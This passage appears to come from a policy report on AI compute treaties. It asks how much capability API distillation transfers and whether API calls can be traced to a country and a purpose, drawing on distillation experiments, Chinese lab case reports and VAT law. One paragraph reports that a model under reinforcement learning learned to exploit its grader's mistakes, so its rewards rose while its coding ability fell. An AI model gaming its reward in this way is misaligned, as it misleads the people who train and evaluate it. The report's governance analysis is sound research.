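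Inspectors who counted only the examples in a finished fine-tuning dataset could miss most of the compute used to make it. Lambert puts fine-tuning datasets at around 1 million prompts, and Olmo 3's had about 20 billion tokens. Our assumed teacher model could generate that many tokens with 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Alibaba alone made about 150 times as many exchanges as such a dataset has prompts. Some of those exchanges helped with other research, but labs also discard answers and use a teacher to clean up or grade what they keep. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean data it had already collected.

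The treaty could also count some compute twice. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, according to Anthropic. Claude had already generated its responses for the original users, so the purchase gave SenseTime more training data without using any more inference compute. If the treaty had counted that compute toward the original users' national totals, counting it toward China's as well would include the same operations in two totals.

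## How much capability the calls carry

A compute account would address country D's worry about rival models only if labs that buy more compute reliably gain more ability. Published distillation experiments can test this fairly directly.

### From a teacher's text to a trained student

A lab starts by choosing prompts. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, about half of them from one collection of mathematics problems. They sent every question to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model through its API and stored the reasoning and answer it returned.

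They then removed failed calls, badly formatted text, and any question that either of two open Qwen models could already solve, since a student model learns little from easy problems. That left 24,496 questions. From these they chose a final 1,000 covering 50 subject areas, favouring questions that the teacher model had reasoned through at length.

Other labs filter by correctness. For its R1 model, DeepSeek generated several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It also dropped answers that mixed languages or were hard to read. The s1 team was less strict because it wanted the student model to learn a way of reasoning. Its automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the final examples correct.

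Next comes fine-tuning. The training program gives the student a question and the teacher's answer up to some point, and the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more likely. Over a whole answer, it tries to reduce this sum:

**loss = −Σ log p(teacher's next token | the question and the answer so far)**

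The loss is small when the student would have written nearly the same text itself.

A teacher can also grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had its model write 16 answers to each question and favoured those that scored above the group's average. A short program can score a mathematics answer, but advice or a poem needs a judge, which can be a strong model. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, describe labs that query a teacher to produce ranked responses for this kind of training.

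A student model learns more from a teacher's worked answer than from a grade on its own attempt. A right-or-wrong grade gives it at most one bit of information, even if the attempt is 5,000 tokens long, while a worked answer gives it something to learn at every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this argument to explain why distillation needs so much less training than reinforcement learning.

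### How often a lab can use one answer

Generated text can be used for training many times. DeepSeek's finished dataset had 804,745 examples, most of them worked solutions in mathematics and code. The company used it to train R1 and then six smaller open models with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. Each model went through the data two or three times, so DeepSeek trained on each example between 14 and 21 times after generating it once. A lab that had bought the same examples through an API could have reused them in the same way, and the provider would have spent compute only on generating them once.

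Labs can reuse grades too. To train R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek had its V3 model compare pairs of answers, four times per pair, and kept 66,000 pairs on which the judgment was clear. It then trained a reward model to predict such judgments. A lab could buy a few hundred thousand judgments from a foreign API, train a reward model on them, and use it to grade millions of answers on domestic compute. That would take far less foreign compute than having the foreign model grade every answer.

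DeepSeek found that a model trained with such a grader eventually learned to exploit the grader's mistakes, so its rewards kept rising while its programming performance fell. The company therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained one copy of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. It fine-tuned another copy on the R1 dataset, without reinforcement learning.

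| Training of the 32B model (% correct) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's answers | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

AIME is a competition for strong American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test. The distilled copy won on all four, with its largest leads on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

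This is good evidence that a teacher's answers can give a small model abilities it would struggle to develop alone. It is weaker evidence that the small model can overtake the teacher. R1, the teacher here, scored 79.8% on AIME, and DeepSeek concluded that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek didn't publish the compute for its reinforcement learning run on a 32-billion-weight model, but Alibaba published GPU-hours for a similar test. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), two copies of an 8-billion-weight model each started at 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised one to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the student's own answers, raised the other to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours.

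Alibaba owned the teacher and could read its token probabilities, advantages that an API customer lacks. The starting model had also been trained on a teacher's answers beforehand. But the tenfold saving is large, and it came with a better score.

### A thousand examples or fifty-nine thousand

If the ability gained were proportional to the compute bought, training on 59 times as many answers from the same teacher should produce a much better model. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on their chosen 1,000 examples and another on the full set. The first run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours, and the second took 394 GPU-hours.

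Training on the small set raised the model's AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%, and training on the full set raised it to 53.3%. On MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, the two trained copies scored within a point of each other. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap between the copies is a single problem, and the study's 95% interval for the full set runs from 13 points worse than the small set to 20 points better. The full set could still have a moderate benefit, but nowhere near a 59-fold one.

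Choosing the examples well made more difference. A thousand examples picked at random from the cleaned-up set gave 36.7%.

The lab needed more than 1,000 calls, though. The team first bought answers to all 59,029 questions, then used the length of the teacher's reasoning to help decide which ones to keep. The final dataset holds less than 2% of those answers.

The choice of teacher matters as well. Muennighoff and colleagues list several models of 32 billion weights that learned from different teachers:

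| Student model | Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 |
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50.0 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 |

Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B used the same number of examples but scored 20 points apart. With R1 as the teacher, going from 17,000 examples to 800,000 added only 9 points, or about three more problems on the exam. The recipes also differed in other ways, so the table can't isolate any one cause, but the number of examples is a poor predictor of the scores.

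A small dataset can do so much because the student model has already been trained. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the trillions of tokens in Qwen's original training included a great deal of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples mainly activated it. If that is right, ability credited to the purchase came from compute Alibaba had already used to train Qwen. A lab with a weaker starting model would presumably gain less from the same answers.

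### Why it matters that the teacher already exists

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of the trade-off. The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model's cross-entropy, which is lower when the model predicts real text better, and fitted equations that predict a student's cross-entropy from its size, its training data and its teacher.

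They split the compute for distillation into three parts. In a slightly simplified form, with N for the number of weights, D for the number of training tokens, and S and T for student and teacher:

**FLOP ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T**

The three terms are, in order, the student's training, the teacher's processing of the student's data, and the teacher's own training. A lab that buys from an API trains the student on its own chips, and its calls cause the provider's chips to run the teacher. The teacher was trained before the lab placed its order.

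The result depends heavily on that third term. If a lab has to train the teacher just to produce one student, it does better to use all the compute to train the student directly. Distillation works better than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a certain amount of student compute, beyond which ordinary training does as well. That amount rises with the student's size.

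API customers save compute because someone else has already trained the model. Counting only inference leaves out the training compute that makes the purchase worthwhile. Counting all of that training compute would hardly be more accurate, because the same training run would be counted in full for every lab that bought answers.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only by changing how well the teacher predicts text. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly can therefore be equally good teachers, even though the large one uses several times as much compute per token. If API use were counted in FLOPs, using the large teacher would add several times as much to a state's compute total for the same benefit to the student. Past a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student, because the student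 could no longer imitate it.

These experiments concern basic text prediction, and the student models learned from the teacher model's full probabilities instead of the plain text that an API returns. So the exact thresholds may not apply when a customer buys worked solutions.

### From copied style to copied skill

Distillation from an API looked less promising in 2023, when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models improved little on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, except on tasks that the training examples covered closely. They had mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT, and the researchers recommended building better base models instead.

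Base models have since improved greatly, and teachers now write out long solutions instead of short replies, which has changed the result, at least for mathematics. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) reports that a student recovered 96.1% of its teacher's mathematical ability, by the paper's own measure, from 2,000 worked answers. The test used primary-school word problems, which are far easier than AIME. At 500 tokens per answer, a teacher with 100 billion active weights could write all 2,000 in about eleven minutes on one H100 at 30% of full speed.

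The same experiment tested whether a provider can protect a model by hiding its token probabilities. Students that learned from only the teacher's few most likely tokens at each step recovered 11.8% of the ability, compared with 56.5% for students that saw all the probabilities. Students that learned from plain worked answers recovered more than either group, so hiding the probabilities would not have protected this teacher.

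On-policy training also works through an ordinary API. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a text-only teacher for Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for a laptop. The student's AIME 2024 score rose from 24% to 65%, and its AIME 2025 score from 21% to 59%. Four methods used the same teacher and student, and their gains on AIME 2024 ranged from 3 to 41 points.

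But on tests of PhD-level science, health questions and following instructions, even the best method added less than 2 points. The 2023 finding therefore still holds in part. A student model can learn a way of working through mathematics from very little of the teacher's output, but it doesn't acquire the rest of the teacher's abilities. A treaty official who wants to know how much capability a million tokens carry would first have to specify the kind of capability.

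### Evidence from Chinese labs

Laboratory tests compare student models that differ in one respect, whereas companies change many things at once. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation had spread well beyond universities. AsiaOne describes Chinese companies developing software to automate distillation, and specialist workers preparing the material for it. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan trained a smaller model to coordinate AI agents, using plans generated by GPT-4o.

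These documents are good evidence of what developers do, but not of how much worse the best Chinese models would be without distillation. Sources disagree about that. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an obvious interest in its own version.

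Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Distillation would produce a lag, because a lab can't query a model before its release, but so would copying published methods. The size of the gap therefore doesn't settle how much capability the API calls carry.

A second Reuters report, from late November 2026, describes something closer to an experiment, because American providers had made distillation harder. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The person also said the new American rule on remote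 access to chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it probably explains little of the delay before then. The safeguards may not explain most of it either, because larger models are harder to train, and GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in the meantime.

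The evidence from Moonshot is also mixed. In *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Constantin (2026) cites a person familiar with the company who said that the safeguards had slowed its work and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Moonshot also rents chips abroad to train its models. If it lost that access completely, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Nobody has given a comparable figure for losing access to the models it distills. Moonshot seems to have found replacements for those models fairly quickly, but it is still looking for chips.

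Sceptics expected roughly this. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies with plenty of their own data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls frontier models' answers a very efficient start for training a model to reason, but argues that they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Wildeford and Bearman, who favour sanctions on distillers, agree that the amount of capability transferred is "unclear and disputed". One reason is that bought answers can interact unpredictably with a lab's other training data and don't always improve the model.

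In its April 2026 memorandum, the White House said that distilled models don't match the original's full performance but appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer consistently held, and pointed to the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed that it was on par with leading Western models such as Claude Fable 5. Accusations that Moonshot had achieved this by distilling Western models followed immediately, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. A strong model could come from distillation or from the lab's own work, since a lab with good engineers can both distill well and do a great deal without distilling.

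Taken together, this evidence makes distillation look like a real help that saves some labs months. It doesn't support a percentage.

### Looking for a conversion factor

A treaty could still try to charge for capability through compute. It would multiply the compute behind bought answers by a factor that reflected how much computing the lab had avoided at home:

**factor = (home compute needed without the answers − home compute used with them) ÷ compute behind the answers**

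DeepSeek's comparison gives most of the numbers for an example. Suppose a foreign lab had bought the R1 dataset through an API and used it to train the 32-billion-weight model.

1. **Without the answers.** The reinforcement learning run had at least 10,000 steps with 512 answers in each, or 5.1 million answers. If each ran to 5,000 tokens, and the model used two operations per weight to write a token and six to learn from it, the run took about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.
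2. **With the answers.** The dataset averaged 5,355 tokens per example, for a total of 4.3 billion. Two and a half passes at six operations per weight took the student about 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.
3. **Behind the answers.** R1 has 37 billion active weights, so writing 4.3 billion tokens took about 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The lab would have saved 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP of domestic compute, 14 times the compute used to generate the answers. If the treaty counted the compute saved, it would add 14 FLOP to the state's total for each FLOP used to generate them.

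That number depends on several choices that could reasonably have been different. It counts only the answers DeepSeek kept. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a total of 5,000 GPU-hours for creating the data, which would be 5.3 × 10²¹ FLOP at 30% of full speed. Using that figure lowers the factor to 0.8, although part of the difference probably reflects slow text generation rather than discarded answers. If the lab trained all six of DeepSeek's smaller models on the data, and each would otherwise have needed its own reinforcement learning run, the factor rises to 58.

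The s1 model, trained on 1,000 examples from a Gemini teacher, scored 50.0% on AIME, 92.6% on MATH-500 and 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, all slightly above DeepSeek's reinforcement learning model. The examples therefore replaced a reinforcement learning run of about the same value as DeepSeek's. Google hasn't published the size of the Gemini teacher, so the table uses assumed values of 100 billion active weights and 5,000 tokens per answer.

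| What counts as bought | Compute behind the answers (FLOP) | Home compute saved (FLOP) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 dataset, all GPU-hours spent creating it, one student | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 0.8 |
| R1 dataset, kept answers only, one student | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 14 |
| R1 dataset, kept answers only, six students | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²² | 58 |
| s1, all 59,029 calls | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 110 |
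| s1, only the 1,000 examples used | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 6,600 |

The highest factor is about 8,000 times the lowest, even though every row starts from the same reinforcement learning run. A treaty that fixed the counting rules, for example by always including discarded answers, would narrow the spread, but the factor for s1 would still be more than 100 times the factor for R1. The comparison also slightly favors s1, because that model started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, while DeepSeek's run started from the raw base model.

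Another difficulty is that the reinforcement learning copy in DeepSeek's test never reached the distilled copy's 72.6% on AIME, so the compute needed to match that score without a teacher is unknown. It might take twice as much compute as that run used, or a hundred times as much, and a small enough model might not get there with any amount. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-weight model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME.

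A complete factor would also include the experiments that the lab could skip because the teacher's developer had already run them. Epoch AI looked for signs of this saving in company accounts. A lab that learns from the leaders should be able to devote more of its research compute to final training runs and less to experiments. MiniMax's accounts fit that pattern, but Z.ai's do not. With only three companies to compare, Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive.

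All these calculations assume that a lab without API access would turn to reinforcement learning. It might instead use another model as its teacher, as Moonshot did. Lambert expects labs to rely more on strong open-weight models as teachers, which removes the need to call Claude or GPT. If the open-weight model were about the same size as the API model, a lab running it on its own chips would use roughly as much compute as the API provider would have used. The home compute saved would then roughly equal the compute bought, and the factor would be about 1.

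That is the only factor that would be easy to defend in a treaty. It adds to the total of the customer's state the compute that would have been recorded if the lab had generated the answers at home, and it doesn't require a forecast of how much a student model will learn. Because it measures the compute needed to replace the calls, it works only while a comparable open-weight teacher model exists. When a closed model can do something that no open one can, its answers may be worth far more than the compute used to produce them, and the experiments don't show how to calculate how much more before the sale. A government worried about those sales would do better to require a licence for them than to negotiate a multiplier.

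## Whether calls can be traced to a country and a purpose

Licensing sensitive sales and counting API use toward the customer's national compute total both depend on the seller knowing who is buying and why. This is hard to establish when millions of small requests pass through shared accounts and resellers. But tracing a call involves four separate questions, and some are much easier to answer than others.

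| Question | What could answer it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute did the call use? | The provider's token counts and the size of its model | High, if the provider is honest |
| Who paid? | The contract, invoice, payment details and network address | High for large contracts, low for small accounts |
| Where is the payer's ultimate parent company? | Company registers and ownership filings | High for well-known companies, low if someone has hidden the ownership |
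| Was it development use? | The pattern of requests, the customer's own statement, or the customer's training data | Low, as long as only the provider looks |

Misidentifying the payer also leads to mistakes about the parent company and the purpose. For example, if the payer on record is a reseller, looking up its parent company may give the wrong country.

### What providers know about a call

Providers already meter every call to bill for it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's Bedrock service and found that all four keep a usage record for each request. The providers also count cached tokens and hidden reasoning tokens separately, so they can avoid the errors outsiders make with these tokens.

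The records are less exact about location. According to Ansari, they show the region that admitted and routed a request, not the chips that ran it. This doesn't affect a host state's total, which is based on the chips themselves, but a provider with data centres in several countries might deduct a sale from the wrong country.

A customer's identity is harder to establish than how much they use. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) surveyed the data collected by companies that rent out chips. They concluded that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter billing data on hardware and hours. Customers could fake much of the rest, such as names, addresses, card details and network addresses. Ansari describes the identity checks at API providers as "not full regulatory KYC" ("know your customer", the checks that banks must make on the people they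 serve).

A provider has to look beyond its own files to find a customer's ultimate parent. Heim and colleagues suggest doing what banks do with risky customers, which is to commission an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns or controls them. They consider this feasible for frontier-scale chip rental because so few customers need that many chips. API providers have far more customers and would have to reserve such reports for the largest. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend automated services that search corporate filings for hidden links. The results depend on the quality of the services' data, and because the 
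services check a buyer before the sale, they can miss a later change of ownership.

No provider has a record of what its customers use the answers for, because any training on them happens later, on someone else's machines. Software can often distinguish between kinds of computing job, and Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that was 95% accurate in a test on ten types of AI model. But every API call is inference, so such a classifier would give the same result for a schoolteacher as for a lab training a model on the answers.

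Anthropic inferred purpose from the requests themselves. In the campaigns it reported in February, hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Any one of those prompts could have come from an ordinary business. The pattern is visible only across many requests, so a lab that buys a few thousand well-chosen answers may not leave a detectable one.

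Avellar and Grunewald's ratings also get lower towards the end of the table. They rate identity checks and audits of compute use as "medium", meaning a sophisticated actor could evade them. They rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as "low", because a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. The comparison would reveal little about an AI lab anyway, because its business is building models but its staff also use APIs for other work, such as drafting letters.

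### Where the trail stops

An honest lab that wants 10 million chip-hours of API use is easy to identify, since it will probably sign a contract, negotiate a discount and pay from a company bank account. Most of the difficulty in tracing calls comes from intermediaries.

A reseller buys access in bulk and sells it on, so the provider's invoice names only the reseller. It can also be unclear which model the customer is using. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that identifies a model by which obscure facts it reliably recalls. Of 28 resold connections in an audit, seven gave answers that didn't match the advertised model. If a reseller substitutes a smaller model, a calculation based on the advertised one will overstate the compute.

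Cloud marketplaces create a milder version of the problem. A company that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud has its account with Amazon, so Amazon holds the customer's details rather than Anthropic. Many software firms also send all their users' requests through a single gateway. A Danish company that sells a document tool to 500 law firms may look to the model provider like one Danish customer.

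Subsidiaries are simpler in principle, because a treaty could use the American headquarters test. The seller would still have to find out who owns the subsidiary.

Anthropic linked about 24,000 false accounts to three named labs by comparing network addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests, and by asking other companies what they had seen. Request metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is good evidence that a determined provider can sometimes trace even disguised customers. However, Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it had but didn't publish the underlying logs, which a treaty body would need to see before counting the compute toward a state's total. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so attributing all its traffic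 to one lab would be wrong.

Open-weight models leave the fewest records. When another company sells access to one, the developer never sees the requests, and a small host may know little about its customers. If a lab runs the model itself, there is no sale to trace.

### What verification research can measure

Heim and colleagues introduced the term "compute accounting" for adding up the compute each cloud customer uses. The simple method multiplies the speed of the chips assigned to a customer by the hours of use and an assumed utilisation rate. A more exact method reads counters on the hardware. Their proposal covers customers who rent chips and excludes ready-made model services, although they note the same methods could help if a government wanted to regulate those too.

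Avellar and Grunewald propose an audit in which cloud companies would report twice a year the FLOP used by each customer above some threshold, with billing and usage records to support the figures. Their formula requires the number of chips each customer used, which is unclear when thousands of API customers share the same hardware. Counting two operations per active parameter per token instead would extend the audit to API customers without much trouble.

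Research on treaties mostly deals with whole data centres. In their MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use "compute accounting" to mean a registry of everything a site's chips have done. The site would have to explain enough of its chip-hours that the rest could not hide a forbidden training run. They call monitoring all copies of a deployed model difficult, and suggest keeping its weights inside one data centre and watching that site closely. These measures could confirm that country C's chips had spent the year serving customers, but not that the customers were in country A.

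More recent technical work has the same limit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that power readings alone could miss hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity in the worst case, although letting inspectors re-run the declared work could cut that to about 6%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a site, so that the operator can later prove that its declared jobs match the traffic. That traffic would include a lab's request whether the account behind it was real or false.

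*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues in a large group led from Oxford, assesses which AI agreements states could verify. It concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they tried today, but could after five years of serious effort. They would have to install special hardware in data centres and build a shared facility that both sides trust. The report treats giving another state access to AI systems as a transfer of resources. It finds that such agreements depend mainly on whether the recipient can show that it won't use the resources against the sender.

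That is close to the problem of development use, and hardware in C's data centres can't solve it because the training happens in A. Inspectors would do better to examine the training data in A, which MIRI's draft would already let them see for larger runs.

### How European VAT assigns a sale to a country

Value added tax (VAT) shows that sellers can routinely assign huge numbers of small online purchases to countries. For electronic services, EU consumers generally pay the VAT of the country where they live, according to the European Commission, while sales to a business are taxable where that business is established. A company in Dublin that sells an app to someone in Lisbon therefore has to know that the buyer lives in Portugal.

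It doesn't need proof. Under the EU regulation's chapter *Place of Taxable Transactions*, the seller usually needs two pieces of evidence that don't contradict each other. The same chapter lists what counts:

- the billing address
- the network address of the device, or another way of locating it
- bank details
- the country code of the phone's SIM card
- the location of a landline
- other commercially relevant information.

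A seller with no more than €100,000 a year in sales to other EU countries needs only one piece of evidence of the customer's location, provided it comes from someone other than the seller or the customer, such as a payment company. If those sales are below €10,000 a year, the seller can apply its own country's VAT.

A lab would normally buy as a business. Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, explains that sellers can check a customer's VAT number in an EU online database, and that they need a number to treat an electronic service as a sale to a business. But a VAT number identifies the buyer, not its owner. If a lab in A buys through an Irish subsidiary, the sale is Irish for tax purposes, whereas the headquarters test would assign it to A.

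VAT law also has a sensible rule for resellers. The regulation's chapter *Taxable Transactions* presumes that an online marketplace which takes part in a sale is the seller. A marketplace that authorises the payment or delivery, or sets the general terms, can't name someone else as the seller. The VAT Committee's *Working paper No 885* (2015) explains that in a chain of resellers, the last one before the consumer normally counts as selling to the consumer. A compute treaty could copy this by requiring whoever bills the final customer to identify that customer.

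But the rule has a drawback when a model provider sells through resellers. In October 2025, the EU's highest court considered in-app purchases made through an Irish company's app store. According to PwC's *VAT on sales made through an App Store via Irish company*, the court treated the store as acting in its own name and placed the developer's sale in Ireland, even though the order confirmations named the developer. A model provider that reported its sales this way would record many purchases in whatever country its resellers had chosen. The customer would appear only in the reseller's report, so the reseller's country would have to belong to the treaty.

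### Why a tax system can live with more error

EU countries failed to collect €128 billion of the VAT due in 2023, or 9.5% of the potential revenue, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. That figure covers all VAT, not only VAT on digital services, and includes losses from bankruptcies as well as fraud. Some of the fraud depends on intermediaries. In "missing trader" fraud, a company collects VAT on a sale and disappears before handing it over. Peeters (2026), in *Developments at EU level for the fight against VAT fraud*, estimates the loss from this type of fraud at €12 billion to €32 billion.

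Governments tolerate these losses because VAT still collects about nine-tenths of the money owed. If a tax office finds a mistake later, it can demand the missing amount with interest. Country D has no such remedy if it learns two years later that A's labs bought training data through a reseller, because the labs have already trained on it.

The incentives also differ. A shopper saves very little by pretending to live in another country, and the government owed the tax wants to find the sale. Under a compute treaty, A's government would rather not have its labs' purchases counted toward its total, so it may not help identify them.

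Ansari judged 13 of 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement methods adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. Ansari judged none adequate against a state that ran the service itself and could therefore falsify its records. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but it is hard to dispute that the methods work less well against a state, especially one that runs the service.

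### What published country shares can tell a treaty

AI companies already publish some national usage figures. In data Anthropic published in 2025, the United States accounted for 21.6% of worldwide Claude.ai use, and India ranked second. India's share was 5.8% in Anthropic's sample of 975,160 conversations from one week in November 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that use remained concentrated after adjusting for population, with the top 20 countries' share of per-capita use rising from 45% to 48%.

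These figures show that a provider can produce national totals without publishing anyone's conversations, but they don't measure each country's compute use. They cover Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat application, and the company's January 2026 summary breaks down API traffic by how automated it is instead of by country. They also count conversations, so a one-line question counts as much as a long coding session that uses a thousand times the compute. A lab that reaches Claude through a reseller would presumably appear under whatever country its connection seemed to come from.

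### If a tenth of the traffic has no known owner

Suppose a compute treaty worked about as well as European VAT. Chips in C spend 30 million chip-hours a year serving foreign API customers, and C's providers can identify the customer's ultimate parent for 27 million of them but not for the other 3 million. Customers from A account for 9 million of the identified hours, including 3.6 million for development use.

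If the treaty counts development use toward both countries, A's account depends heavily on what the treaty assumes about the missing tenth. A's own chips use its full limit of 40 million chip-hours.

| Assumption about the unidentified 3 million chip-hours | A's development purchases (millions) | A's account (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None went to A's labs | 3.6 | 43.6 |
| The mix was the same as for identified sales | 4.0 | 44.0 |
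| All went to A's labs for development | 6.6 | 46.6 |

A 10% gap in C's customer records therefore leaves A's development purchases uncertain by up to 83%. Customers who hide their identity are probably not a random sample, so the middle row, the natural statistical guess, may be wrong. A lab near its limit has far more reason than a hospital to buy through a false account.

An error that is tolerable in a national total can easily hide everything one lab bought. Three million chip-hours on H100s running at 30% of full speed come to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the ceiling that MIRI's draft sets for any training run. Even if the providers failed to identify just 1% of their sales, the gap would be 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 19 times the lowest estimate for the distillation campaigns Anthropic reported in February.

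### Customers' privacy and providers' secrets

Inspectors can find out how much compute a call used, who paid for it and who owns the payer without reading any prompts. They might need to read prompts to judge the call's purpose, and that judgment is less certain than the other three findings. Ansari argues that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that it is unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow enough of it.

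Providers also delete the evidence fairly quickly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none of their content. Google's standard period is 90 days. An inspector who arrived at the end of the year would find most of the prompts gone, although billing records generally last longer. A treaty could require providers to keep prompts for a year, but that would expose a year of customers' private questions to hackers and government surveillance.

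*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes an objection that know-your-customer rules, which require cloud companies to check customers' identities, conflict with privacy law. It also discusses automated monitoring that keeps a log only when a precise filter detects a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Such a filter would be much harder to build for distillation, because the requests are often ordinary mathematics and coding problems.

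The accounts could reveal trade secrets. If a provider published both the tokens and the FLOP for a sale, anyone could divide the FLOP by the tokens to estimate how many active parameters its model had. Competitors could infer from a customer's monthly volume when it was preparing a new product. An independent auditor could see the detailed figures and report only national totals, but both governments would have to trust the auditor.

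Secure hardware may eventually reduce the need for that trust. Chips can already run work in a sealed area and produce a cryptographic statement of which program ran, without revealing the data. Ansari found that none of the four providers offered this through its model API, and estimated that it was two to three years away. Such a statement would help prove which model answered a request, but not who sent it.

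### Four substitutes for tracing every call

A treaty could require providers to identify a customer only above a certain volume of use. MIRI's draft requires approval for a training run at 10²² FLOP. If the threshold for customers were 10²² FLOP a year, a customer of a model with 100 billion active parameters would reach it after 50 billion tokens, which would cost $250,000 at $5 per million tokens. Schools and most small businesses would stay below that. Providers could count usage without looking at customers' data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar proposal for rented chips, in which the provider adds up chip-hours and warns customers as they approach the limit.

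The threshold would have to apply to each parent company, not each account. The campaigns Anthropic reported in February averaged about 690 exchanges per account, or 3.4 million tokens, worth about $17, if each exchange used 5,000 tokens. Even if Anthropic had known who owned every account, only MiniMax, with about 65 billion tokens, would have passed the threshold. Moonshot would have reached 17 billion and DeepSeek less than 1 billion. Customers can also divide purchases among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

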